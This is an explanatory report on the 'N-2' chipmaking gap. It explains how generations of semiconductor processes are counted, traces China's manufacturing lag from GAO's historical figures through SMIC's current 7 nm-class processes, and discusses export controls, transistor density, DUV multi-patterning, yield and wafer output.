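# The "N-2" technology gap: measuring a two-generation lag in chipmaking and what it means for strategic competition

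## What it means to be two chip generations behind

In chipmaking, "N-2" means a manufacturing process two generations older than N, the most advanced one in volume production. Each new generation, or node, lets a factory fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing, onto the same area of silicon. The term comes up mostly in arguments about China, whose chipmakers trail those of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and about whether other governments can or should keep them behind.

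### Wafers, foundries and generations

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a film, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), and etch away the unwanted material. They repeat this layer by layer until the wafer holds many copies of the same chip, which the factory then cuts apart. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an investigation of China's chip industry by the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 250 steps and put the cost of a new factory in China at over $1 billion. Costs have risen steeply since. In July 2026 the Taiwanese company TSMC announced four more wafer and packaging plants in Arizona for $100 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

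Few companies can spend on that scale, so much of the industry splits design from manufacture, with companies called foundries making chips that others design. TSMC is the largest foundry (Taipei Times, 2025), and Fortune (2025) put Taiwan's share of advanced chip production at more than 90%. China's largest and most advanced foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

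A country can lead in designing chips while being well behind in making them. In late 2018, only Apple and the Chinese company Huawei sold smartphones with 7-nanometre processors, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Both designed the chips themselves and paid TSMC to make them. When US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, its designers were as good as before, but they now depended on what SMIC could manufacture. This report uses "lag" to mean a lag in manufacturing.

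The older way to mark a generation is by feature size, the smallest dimension a process can pattern. Under the convention of the time, as given by GAO, a move from 0.35 micron to 0.25 micron (a micron is a millionth of a metre) is one generation, and each generation's features are about 28% smaller than the last. Because transistors shrink in both length and width, each one needs about 52% (0.72 × 0.72) of the silicon its predecessor did, and nearly twice as many fit on a wafer. After two generations, a transistor needs only about 27% of the original area. By that arithmetic, a factory two generations behind gets a little over a quarter as many transistors from each wafer as the leader does.

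That ideal case assumes that the chips work. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function, tends to fall as features shrink. GAO's experts said that engineers could tune a machine to print finer features than it was designed for, but that beyond a certain point falling yield raised total costs. A laboratory sample of a new generation of chips is therefore weak evidence that the generation is in production.

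Neither a node's name nor any single dimension is enough to show which generation a process belongs to. Names were loose even when they referred to real lengths. In SMIC's *2019 Annual Report*, "0.25 micron" also covers processes at 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19 micron. In recent generations the name is only a label. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor from SMIC's 7-nanometre class (a nanometre, or nm, is a thousandth of a micron). Its transistor gates repeat every 57 nm, and its finest wires every 32.5 nm. The finest wires in Intel's newest processors, built on a process called 18A, repeat every 36 nm. SMIC is ahead of Intel by this measure, a result Ahmad and Wagner call true but cherry-picked, since SMIC's process is well behind in speed and power use.

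### Counting back from N

TSMC's current processes are the simplest example. The company planned to begin mass production of its 2 nm process in Taiwan in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024). *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) described that process ramping up in several factories at once. The next full step, A14, should enter mass production in 2028.

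| Position | TSMC process, late 2026 | TSMC process once A14 is in production |
|---|---|---|
| N | N2 (2 nm) | A14 (1.4 nm) |
| N-1 | N3 (3 nm) | N2 (2 nm) |
| N-2 | N5 (5 nm) | N3 (3 nm) |

"N-2" is easily confused with "N2", TSMC's name for one particular process. "N-2" means two generations behind the leading process, so the process it refers to changes over time. Today it is N5, and it will be N3 once A14 enters volume production. A company still on 3 nm will then go from one generation behind to two.

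An N-2 process is not necessarily obsolete. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC is building another 3 nm factory in Tainan, with production due to start in the first half of 2028, and is converting some of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm. If both schedules hold, the factory will open in the same year that 3 nm becomes N-2.

The improvement from one generation to the next has also changed over time. TSMC promises that A14 will pack at least 1.2 times as many transistors into a given area as N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. The 28% rule of 2002 implied a factor of about 1.9. Shrinking transistors also used to make chips faster and reduce their power use almost automatically. Ahmad and Wagner note that this ended in the mid-2000s, when voltage and frequency no longer improved in step with transistor size. A two-generation lag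 in 2028 is therefore not equivalent to one in 2002, and any count of the gap needs a stated measure.

### SMIC's names count forward

SMIC's names for its recent processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, count steps forward from its own 14 nm process, not generations ahead of the industry leader. Liang Mong Song, then SMIC's co-chief executive, explained the naming to investors in early 2020, in remarks reproduced in CDRinfo's *China's SMIC Says Its N-1 Production Process Could Partially Compete With 7nm* (2020), whose headline misprints N+1 as "N-1". Liang said that, compared with 14 nm, N+1 ran 20% faster, used 57% less power and needed 63% less area for logic. That put it very close to other companies' 7 nm processes in power and size but behind in speed, where Liang estimated the market benchmark was an improvement of about 35%.

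SMIC's N+1, N+2 and N+3 processes all belong to the 7 nm class. The first N+1 chips were simple ones for mining cryptocurrency. SMIC used N+2 to make the processor in Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone, released in August 2023, and CSIS describes both processes as 7 nm. SMIC uses N+3 to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's later Mate 80 phones. Ahmad and Wagner class N+3 as SMIC's third version of 7 nm, with about the same transistor density as N6, TSMC's refinement of its own 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 is still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

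These judgements come from teardowns, in which a laboratory buys a phone, slices through the processor and measures the structures under an electron microscope. Outsiders have little other evidence. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* explains that SMIC had published no roadmap that would settle which node the Kirin 9030 used. The plus signs show how many times SMIC has improved on its 14 nm process. They don't directly measure how far it is behind TSMC, which also advanced during those years.

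### Three uses of one label

"N-2" and "two generations behind" can refer to a measurement, a US practice or a Taiwanese rule.

As a measurement, "two generations behind" is an estimate of how far Chinese manufacturing trails the leading edge, meaning the best process in commercial volume production anywhere. The estimate changes as either side advances.

Senior officials told GAO in 2001 that the US government had an unwritten practice of trying to keep China's chip manufacturing two generations behind the commercial state of the art when it decided which equipment could be sold there. The Commerce, Defense and State departments later denied that this was the goal of US policy.

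In Taiwan, N-2 is a rule that lets the island's chipmakers use a process in factories abroad only if it is two generations behind the best process at home. Tom's Hardware reported that it tightens an earlier N-1 rule, and it would apply to TSMC in Arizona as well as in China.

US officials described an aim of keeping China two generations behind, but GAO visited China's newest factories and concluded that the best of them were one generation behind or less.

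### Licences and dual-use goods

An export licence is a government's permission to sell a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive goods, which had about 2,400 items in 2002, and whether an item needs a licence often depends on where it is going. The seller applies, the Commerce, Defense and State departments review the application, and the government refuses it, approves it, or approves it with conditions on how the buyer may use the goods. A separate Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that the government considers a risk, and sellers need a licence to sell them controlled goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), foreign firms that use US technology to make chips for Huawei have also needed a licence since 2020.

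SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020, but companies could still get licences to supply it. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 such licences, worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS.

Most of the goods at issue are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The category grows as military technology comes into civilian use. According to GAO, chips made from gallium arsenide instead of silicon were once used only in aerospace and military equipment, but by 2002 they were common in mobile phones. Chipmaking equipment is especially awkward to license because a machine that prints phone processors can also print parts for a radar, so a licensing officer has to judge the buyer as well as the machine.

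Several countries sell such machines, so if one government blocks a sale, the buyer may just go to a competitor. For that reason governments also coordinate through export-control regimes, groups of states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and then license exports under their own laws. The regime that covers chipmaking equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. It had 33 members in 2002, including Russia, but China is not a member.

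### Why governments care about the lag

Defense Department experts told GAO that China's new factories could supply chips for military uses including command and control, communications, surveillance and missile guidance. One senior official expected China's progress to contribute to advanced radar. The experts also saw an advantage for China in having the factories at home, since foreign governments would find it harder to cut off a domestic supply in a long war.

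This argument is a stronger reason for concern about China having a capable chip industry than about the newest generation in particular. Weapons take many years to develop and often carry old chips. GAO found that in 2002 China's best factories could already make chips with finer features than those in some of the most advanced US weapons.

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the newest chip generations more important. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on large groups of processors working together, and serving the finished model to users takes more processors. Older manufacturing puts fewer transistors on each chip, and the chips generally use more electricity per calculation, so a country that is behind needs more chips and more power to do the same work. The Congressional Research Service describes US controls since 2018 as an attempt to limit China's AI computing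 as well as its chipmaking. US officials worry in particular about China's policy of using commercial advances for military purposes, which China calls military-civil fusion.

In a 2014 policy, before those controls began, China's government set a target of building a world-leading chip industry, in every part of the supply chain, by 2030. According to CSIS, self-sufficiency in chips became a top national security priority as well as an industrial one after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and then restricted Huawei, with more than $100 billion in government support.

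## How a gap in generations is calculated

Converting two feature sizes into a number of generations requires a rule for how much features shrink with each generation. GAO used a reduction of about 28%, which makes it possible to calculate China's lag in any year with a figure for each side. The rule works well for the processes of the 1980s and 1990s but poorly for today's, because their names no longer correspond to any measurement. Even for the earlier years, the result depends on which factories and processes the calculation includes.

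### The formula

A 28% cut leaves 72% of the original length, so moving forward one generation means multiplying the feature size by 0.72. Moving forward n generations means multiplying it by 0.72 n times over. If the follower's feature size is F and the leader's is L, the gap is the value of n for which F × 0.72ⁿ = L. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

generations behind = ln(F / L) ÷ ln(1 / 0.72)

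Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the second term is always about 0.329. The gap depends only on the ratio of the two sizes, so a company at 2 microns is 2.1 generations behind a leader at 1 micron, and so is a company at 20 nm behind a leader at 10 nm.

The formula matches how the industry counted generations at the time. Successive processes were 0.35, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13 micron, each 71% or 72% as large as the one before, so the formula counts each step as almost exactly one generation. For the 0.8-micron processor in the F-22 fighter and the 0.18-micron chips that China could make, the formula gives a gap of 4.5 generations, which is consistent with GAO's count of "at least four".

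GAO restricted its definition to silicon chips with very large numbers of components. In a letter that GAO printed with its report, the Defense Department likewise said that generations apply only to digital silicon chips. This count excludes chips made from gallium arsenide and similar compounds, which matter for radar and satellites.

### China's lag from 1986 to 2007

GAO collected its figures from Intel, factories in China, an academic expert and the industry's technology roadmap. In 2008 GAO extended the series to 2007. The last column below shows the formula's results for those figures.

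| Year | Finest process in China (microns) | Finest process in the US (microns) | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994 or 1995 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001 or 2002 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2003 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 2005 | 0.09 | 0.065 | 1.0 |
| 2007 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 |

GAO's figures show that the gap first widened, from 4.9 generations to 6.5, although GAO wrote in 2002 that it had "rapidly narrowed" since 1986. Between the first two rows, American manufacturers advanced by 3.2 generations and factories in China by only 1.6. The gap then narrowed very quickly, as the best process in China improved by four generations in the two or three years to 1997 while the best American one improved by one.

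Measuring the gap in microns hides its early widening. The two sides were 4 microns apart in 1986 and 2.65 microns apart in the mid-1990s, so the gap shrinks by a third on a chart with a linear scale, even though it grew by a third in generations. The Defense Department objected to GAO's draft chart for this reason and asked for a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. GAO used one in its 2008 update.

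The jump after 1995 also shows that the series tracks the best process running in China, mostly on imported machines, rather than what Chinese companies could have built alone, which would have been much further behind. Of the eight newest major factories that GAO listed in 2002, five were joint ventures with foreign companies, and foreign capital had paid for the other three, including SMIC's. GAO also found that chipmaking equipment built in China was not good enough for modern factories. The Commerce Department made a similar point in 2008, asking GAO to describe the capabilities of "companies in China" rather than those of China. GAO agreed and changed its text.

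### The same gap in years

A lag in years is the time since the leader reached the follower's current feature size.

GAO's American figures start in 1986, too late to compare with China's older processes, but Intel's chips can represent the leading edge before then. The Computer History Museum's *Intel "x86" Family and the Microprocessor Wars* gives 3.2 microns for a processor it dates to 1976, 1.5 microns for one from 1982 and 0.8 micron for one from 1989. Other lists of Intel's chips date some of these sizes up to four years later, so the older entries below are ranges.

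| Year | Finest process in China (microns) | When US companies had it | Years behind | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1974–79 | 7–12 | 4.9 |
| 1994 or 1995 | 3 | 1976–79 | 15–19 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 1989–93 | 4–8 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 1994–95 | 4–5 | 2.0 |
| 2001 or 2002 | 0.18 | 1999 | 2–3 | 1.0 |

The gap in generations and the gap in years move in the same direction here, but there is no fixed conversion between them. GAO equated two generations with "about 3 to 4 years". In 1999, when China was two generations behind on GAO's figures, it was four to five years behind. GAO's conversion assumes that the leader takes one and a half to two years per generation. In its data, American companies took at least two and a half years per generation from 1986 to the mid-1990s, and about two years from 1997 onwards. Four years is therefore a fair conversion for the period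 around 2002, while three years would require a faster pace than any in the series. GAO's conversions still varied in 2008, when it described the 1986 gap as five generations or ten years, and a gap of one generation as one to two years.

The gap in generations and the gap in years diverge whenever the leader changes speed. If the leader and the follower both stop advancing, the gap in generations stays the same, but the gap in years grows by one every year. If the leader speeds up, a follower can fall back by a generation and still trail by only a short time.

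A lag in years doesn't predict how long catching up will take. In the mid-1990s, factories in China were using processes that American companies had used 15 to 19 years earlier. The best American process was then 0.35 micron, and China had it by 1999, four or five years later. American companies and their suppliers had spent the intervening years developing each process in turn, but factories in China could skip most of those processes by buying newer machines. How quickly a follower catches up depends heavily on whether anyone will sell it the equipment, which a lag in years doesn't measure.

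### The dispute over 2001

GAO's conclusion that the best factories in China were one generation behind or less was controversial within the US government. The Defense Department wrote that China was "still closer to two generations behind". The two agencies agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about which numbers to put in. In its reply to the State Department, GAO described 0.25-micron equipment at Motorola's factory in Tianjin as two generations behind a leading edge of 0.13 micron, which matches the formula's result.

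The leader's figure was uncertain. GAO used 0.13 micron, which industry regarded as the state of the art in 2001, but a microelectronics expert at the US Naval Research Laboratory told GAO that the best process in commercial production worldwide was still 0.18 micron. Using 0.18 micron instead would reduce the calculated gap by one generation.

For the follower there were at least four candidates:

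| China's level in 2001 | Generations behind if the leader was at 0.18 | Generations behind if the leader was at 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 micron: finest process outside the three newest factories | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 micron: SMIC, according to the Defense Department | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.18 micron: SMIC, according to GAO | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.13 micron: the same equipment, fine-tuned | −1.0 | 0 |

The Defense Department took its figure of 0.25 micron from a November 2001 company press release. It added that SMIC, Motorola and a third new company, Grace, had "no production of note" in China that year. Without those three, the finest process in GAO's list of factories was 0.30 micron, at Central Semiconductor. GAO replied that its own figure came from primary sources, including SMIC's president, and that it had later checked the figure with the company. It also said the factories "currently contain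 equipment capable of producing" chips one generation behind or less.

That reply does not answer the objection, because having equipment that can make a chip is not the same as making it in quantity. GAO's own table marked SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month as planned production. If a generation counts only once it is in volume production, as people normally require of the leader, the Defense Department described China in 2001 more accurately. GAO's description better fit what China would soon be able to make, and its series had China at 0.13 micron by 2003.

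The bottom row of the table depends on fine-tuning machines beyond their design. GAO counted fine-tuning because it reasoned that this fits more chips on each wafer, which is how "one generation" became "one generation or less". The Defense Department disagreed, saying that fine-tuning produces smaller and faster transistors but "does not significantly increase the number of transistors per unit area", and that a significant increase requires the next generation of lithography machines. If so, a fine-tuned factory has improved its transistors without moving up a generation in the sense that matters for cost. Against a leader at 0.18 micron, counting fine-tuning also puts China a full generation ahead of the world, and the fact that nobody believed this is a good reason not to count it.

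The Defense Department also cited a 2001 RAND Corporation study, *The Military Potential of China's Commercial Technology*, which put China six to eight years behind. At about two years per generation, that is three or four generations, while the department's own estimate was two. The age of RAND's data probably explains the difference. GAO noted that RAND had used industry figures from 1997, and for that year GAO's series gives a gap of 3.5 generations, or four to eight years. RAND's estimate was reasonable for 1997, but by GAO's figures the gap had since closed by more than two generations, so an estimate based on data three or four years old could be wrong by more than the gap that remained.

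RAND and the Defense Department both expected China to catch up in about 2008 if the trend continued. But in July 2008, according to GAO, the most advanced company in China was producing at 65 nm and American companies at 45 nm, a gap of one generation, the same as in 2001. After gaining rapidly in the late 1990s, China had then advanced at the same rate as the United States.

### The best factory and the typical one

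These figures describe the most advanced factory in each country. Most chips made in China used much older processes. GAO cited an estimate for 2006 from the equipment makers' trade association, Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International. By that estimate, 82% of China's production capacity used 180 to 500 nm processes, four to seven generations behind the state of the art, and about 7% of the chips produced were made at 90 nm or below, one generation behind or less.

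This estimate uses two different leading edges. By the formula, 180 nm is 4.2 generations behind 45 nm and 500 nm is 7.3 behind, which matches "four to seven". But 90 nm is two generations behind 45 nm and only one behind 65 nm. If the leading edge is 45 nm throughout, some of the 7% belongs in the two-generation group. American companies moved from 65 to 45 nm between 2005 and 2007, so an estimate made in 2006 and published in 2008 could easily mix the two leading edges.

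A country's best factory is the right measure of whether it can make a certain chip at all, but it indicates little about how many the country can make, which also matters for computing power.

### Why the formula fails on modern names

For TSMC's current processes, the formula gives 2.8 generations between 5 nm and 2 nm, with 1.6 from 5 to 3 and 1.2 from 3 to 2. TSMC's own sequence of 5, 3, 2 has two steps, and 5 nm is today's N-2 by that count. The results differ because the formula uses the numbers in the process names as lengths.

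IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors* explains that in the 1970s and 1980s the node number matched two real dimensions: the length of the transistor's gate, which switches it on and off, and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. These dimensions began to diverge in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers started shrinking gates faster than everything else to gain speed. Transistors at the 130 nm node had gates only 70 nm long.

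So the 0.13 micron in GAO's table for 2001 was already partly a label rather than a measured length. The formula still worked because the numbers in node names kept shrinking by about the same ratio each generation, and they remained a reliable guide to how tightly a process packed its transistors. TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, a reprint of an Intel article, reports that the steps from 90 nm to 65, 45 and 32 nm each allowed twice as many transistors in a given area.

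The same article criticizes some companies for later moving to new node names with "minimal or no density increase". Intel competed with those companies and had an interest in making this criticism, but people outside Intel drew similar conclusions. *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), from the engineers' professional body IEEE, has a figure titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature".

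Intel's node names had also stopped matching the dimensions of its chips. *The Node Is Nonsense*, another version of the IEEE Spectrum article, gives the dimensions of the company's 22 nm process of 2011. Its gates were 26 nm long, its half-pitch was 40 nm, and the upright silicon fins that carried the current were 8 nm wide. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer who was working on a replacement for the node number, told the magazine that the number had "by then absolutely no meaning".

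Using measured lengths instead does not fix the formula, because the result depends on which length is chosen. In Intel's 22 nm process, the widest and narrowest of those three dimensions differ by a factor of five, which the formula would count as 4.9 generations, as large as China's whole lag in 1986. Comparing the same dimension in two processes is better but can still mislead. Applied to the wire spacings that Ahmad and Wagner measured, the formula puts SMIC's N+3 process ahead of Intel's 18A by 0.3 generations, although N+3 is the weaker process overall.

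Counting named steps avoids the arithmetic but requires deciding what counts as a step. If every new name counted, SMIC's N+1, N+2 and N+3 would be three generations instead of one. The count also depends on whose list of steps is used, because different companies keep different lists.

### Counting transistors instead

The obvious replacement for feature size is transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. It measures directly what a smaller feature size was supposed to deliver. GAO had already moved in this direction by 2008, when it described each new generation as a doubling of the number of transistors on a wafer. With that definition the formula becomes:

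generations behind = ln(leader's density / follower's density) ÷ ln 2

This is nearly the same unit as before, since a 28% cut in feature size almost doubles density.

Calculating the gap from density instead of process names can change the result considerably. SMIC reported that N+1 reduced logic area by 63% compared with its 14 nm process, which means 2.7 times the density, or 1.4 generations. Treating the names as lengths and comparing 14 nm with 7 nm gives 2.1 generations. The density figure is SMIC's own claim and covers only logic, the circuits that calculate, but it describes a physical property of the chip.

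Density also measures how much smaller the steps have become. If TSMC's A14 delivers the promised minimum of 1.2 times the density of N2, that is about a quarter of a doubling, so roughly four such steps would make one generation in GAO's sense. If two steps were that small, a company at N-2 would be about half a doubling behind, and the leader would fit 1.44 times as many transistors into the same area.

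One problem with a single density figure is that it depends on which transistors are counted. Logic circuits, memory cells and radio circuits pack transistors at different densities, so one process can yield many figures depending on the design. A company that quotes the figure for its most compact logic will look better than one that quotes the average for a finished phone processor. The Intel article called for an industry-wide standard and named the variety of designs as one of the main difficulties.

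In 2020, H.-S. Philip Wong, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues proposed measuring chip technology by three densities together, each counted per square millimetre: logic transistors, memory cells in DRAM (the separate chips that serve as a computer's main memory), and connections between the processor and that memory. Moore, in *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, reports that the best technology of the time scored 38 million, 383 million and 12,000, which the group would write as [38M, 383M, 12K].

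The third number differs most from the old system. Moving data between processor and memory takes time and energy, and adding transistors doesn't help a processor that is waiting for data. More connections reduce the wait, so a chipmaker can improve a computer without shrinking its transistors. Neither a node name nor logic density would reflect that improvement.

Measuring a national lag this way gives three gaps instead of one. An imaginary country whose best chips score [19M, 383M, 3K] would be one doubling behind the leading technology of 2020 in logic, level with it in memory and two doublings behind in connections. No single "N-minus" number describes that position, and averaging the three gaps would hide the lag in connections, which most needs attention. The figures also describe a complete system, whose parts may come from several countries. If the imaginary country imports its memory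 chips, whoever measures the gap has to decide whether to credit the memory score to that country or to its supplier.

None of the three densities measures speed or power use, so a comparison based on them would not show that N+1 is slower than other companies' 7 nm processes.

Density also doesn't account for yield, the share of chips that work. If two foundries make the same chip at the same density, but 80% of the chips work at one and 40% at the other, the first gets twice as many working transistors from each wafer, as large an advantage as a full generation used to bring.

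## How far behind Chinese chipmaking is now

In late 2026, SMIC's most advanced confirmed process, N+3, is in the 7 nm class, while TSMC is producing chips at 2 nm. TSMC's generations run 7, 5, 3, 2, so SMIC is three behind, one more than "N-2" implies. The gap is smaller when measured by transistor density, at roughly one doubling. It is much larger for chips made only with Chinese equipment, because there is no public evidence that any 7 nm chip on the market was made without foreign equipment.

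### What a teardown measures

In a June 2026 teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner measured the standard cells in Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor. Standard cells are the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble logic circuits.

Transistor density depends largely on the distance from one gate to the next and the height of a cell. The smaller the product of the two, the more transistors fit. In N+3, the gates are 57 nm apart and the cells are 228 nm tall. For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner cut open a cheap MediaTek processor made on TSMC's N6, where the gates are also 57 nm apart but the cells are 240 nm tall. SMIC's cells are therefore 5% smaller, which gives N+3 a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6.

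SMIC's N+3 process fits about 1.22 times as many transistors into a given area as its previous process, N+2, because both dimensions shrank by 9.5% (1 ÷ 0.905²). That is 0.29 of a doubling in the roughly two years between the Mate 60 Pro and the Mate 80, compared with the full doubling that leading companies achieved in the same time around 2002.

Ahmad and Wagner also give figures for newer processes. The last column below converts each figure into doublings, which is how GAO defined a generation in 2008.

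| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Doublings ahead of SMIC's N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | −0.1 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | 0 |
| TSMC N5 | about 138 | 0.3 |
| Intel 18A, densest version | about 184 | 0.7 |
| TSMC N2 | at least 230 | at least 1.0 |

The N2 figure is inferred from the density of 460.2 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculate for an AMD processor, which stacks an N2 chip on one made with N3P, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process. If the densities of the two layers add up, N2 should account for at least half of the total because it is the newer process. On this measure, TSMC's three named steps since 7 nm amount to little more than one old-style generation.

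A teardown can't reveal yield, the share of chips that work, because the laboratory examines only working chips. A phone on sale shows that SMIC made enough good processors to supply it, but not how many it threw away, how many wafers it ran or what each wafer cost. TechInsights has reconstructed the full set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer, for the Kirin 9030 Pro. The number of masks is indirect evidence of cost, since each one requires another pass through a lithography machine.

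Ahmad and Wagner could tell from their slices how many times SMIC had subdivided a pattern, but not whether it had used DUV or EUV light, so even the type of light is partly inferred. They also warn that their absolute dimensions are approximate because they come from a handful of cuts.

### How DUV machines print 7 nm chips

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has barred it from selling them to China since 2019. SMIC therefore has to use DUV machines, which print coarser patterns because their light has a longer wavelength. The wavelength is 193 nm for DUV and 13.5 nm for EUV, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

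The best DUV machines sharpen the image by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. Even so, a single exposure cannot print lines that repeat more often than about every 80 nm. The Kirin 9030's middle wiring layers are close to that limit, but its transistors and lowest wires repeat every 30 to 40 nm.

SMIC closes the difference with multi-patterning, which turns one coarse printed pattern into a finer one. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements suggest that for the fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor, SMIC starts with a pattern that repeats every 128 nm and halves the spacing twice:

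1. A DUV machine prints parallel temporary lines, 128 nm from one to the next.
2. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film, then etch it back until it remains only on their sides. Each line now has a narrow wall to its left and another to its right.
3. A further etch removes the temporary lines. The walls remain, and they repeat every 64 nm.
4. The factory coats and etches the walls in the same way, which leaves thinner walls every 32 nm.
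5. Extra exposures mark the places where lines need cutting or removing, and a final etch transfers the pattern into the silicon.

One round of halving is called double patterning, and two rounds are called quadruple patterning. Double patterning is enough for SMIC's wires at 38 and 40 nm, but the lowest wiring layer, at 32.5 nm, needs quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6 reaches nearly the same density with wires at about 40 nm, so those wires don't need quadruple patterning. For patterns too irregular to build from parallel lines, a factory can split the layer between several masks and print them one after another.

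The same method could in principle match TSMC's 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a hypothetical N+4 with gates 54 nm apart and cells 198 nm tall, or 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. To connect such small cells, SMIC would have to move one more wiring layer, and probably two, to quadruple patterning. Intel once reached a similar gate spacing without EUV, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combined changes to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. No public teardown has yet found a product made with a SMIC process of that density.

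### What the extra steps cost

Each added exposure uses machine time that could go to another wafer, and the coating and etching that accompany it require more machines and materials. A modern 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute report. With DUV, a factory must print the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or four times. On those figures, multi-patterning adds 12 to 36 exposures, an increase of 15% to 45%.

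The report's own estimate is higher, with Chinese factories using one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC. The two calculations are compatible only if many of the 80 steps run on simpler machines, which the report's estimate doesn't count.

Extra steps also reduce yield. Each exposure has to line up precisely with the pattern already on the wafer, and each etch can damage a line. If 99% of chips survived each of 36 extra exposures, only about 70% would survive all of them (0.99³⁶), before counting the losses that every factory has.

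There is no reliable public figure for SMIC's yield. The American Enterprise Institute report puts the cost of SMIC's 5 nm process at 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. It cites a March 2025 item on the hardware news site TechPowerUp about a process that SMIC was reportedly on track to finish that year. The processor in Huawei's next flagship phone used N+3, which fell well short of 5 nm. The figures are therefore projections for a process that nobody outside SMIC has publicly examined.

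If SMIC's yield is 20%, the 40–50% premium makes sense only as a difference in cost per wafer, not per working chip. If TSMC's yield is 80%, SMIC would need four times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. If each wafer also cost 45% more, a working chip would cost 5.8 times as much as TSMC's. The premium therefore greatly understates what a customer or a government would have to pay for usable chips at that yield.

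### How many wafers China can make

China's output of its most advanced chips is small. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, put it at fewer than 20,000 wafers in February, presumably per month, the industry's usual unit. Nikkei's sources said China was aiming for 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its chip generations, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

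Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm chips too, although heise expects it to produce only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Demand still exceeds supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's production as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them.

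These low volumes are more likely to result from problems with yield, other equipment or experience with the process than from a shortage of lithography machines. The American Enterprise Institute report estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024 alone, enough to make several million 7 nm-class wafers. Actual output is below 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. The estimate assumes that each machine runs nonstop at its theoretical maximum and makes nothing else, whereas Chinese factories also need these machines for older generations. But even if the true capacity is much lower than estimated, the machines could make far more 7 nm-class wafers than Chinese factories now produce.

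### Stacked chips and density

Huawei's newest processor makes density harder to interpret. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the chip is 55% denser than its predecessor on the same manufacturing node. The gain comes from LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking one chip on another and joining them with very short vertical connections.

*华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes photographs of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro that show two pieces of silicon, each about 121 square millimetres. One holds the main logic and the other mostly memory. An online analyst attributes the first to the N+3 process and the second to N+2, but no laboratory has confirmed this. Huawei says the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro.

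Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre for its new chip is not comparable with TSMC's similar figure for N2. Huawei's figure for the older chip, 155 million, is 37% higher than the one Ahmad and Wagner calculated for the same process. Its figure for the new chip also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Counting the area of both layers reduces the density to 119 million, which is lower than Huawei's figure for the older chip.

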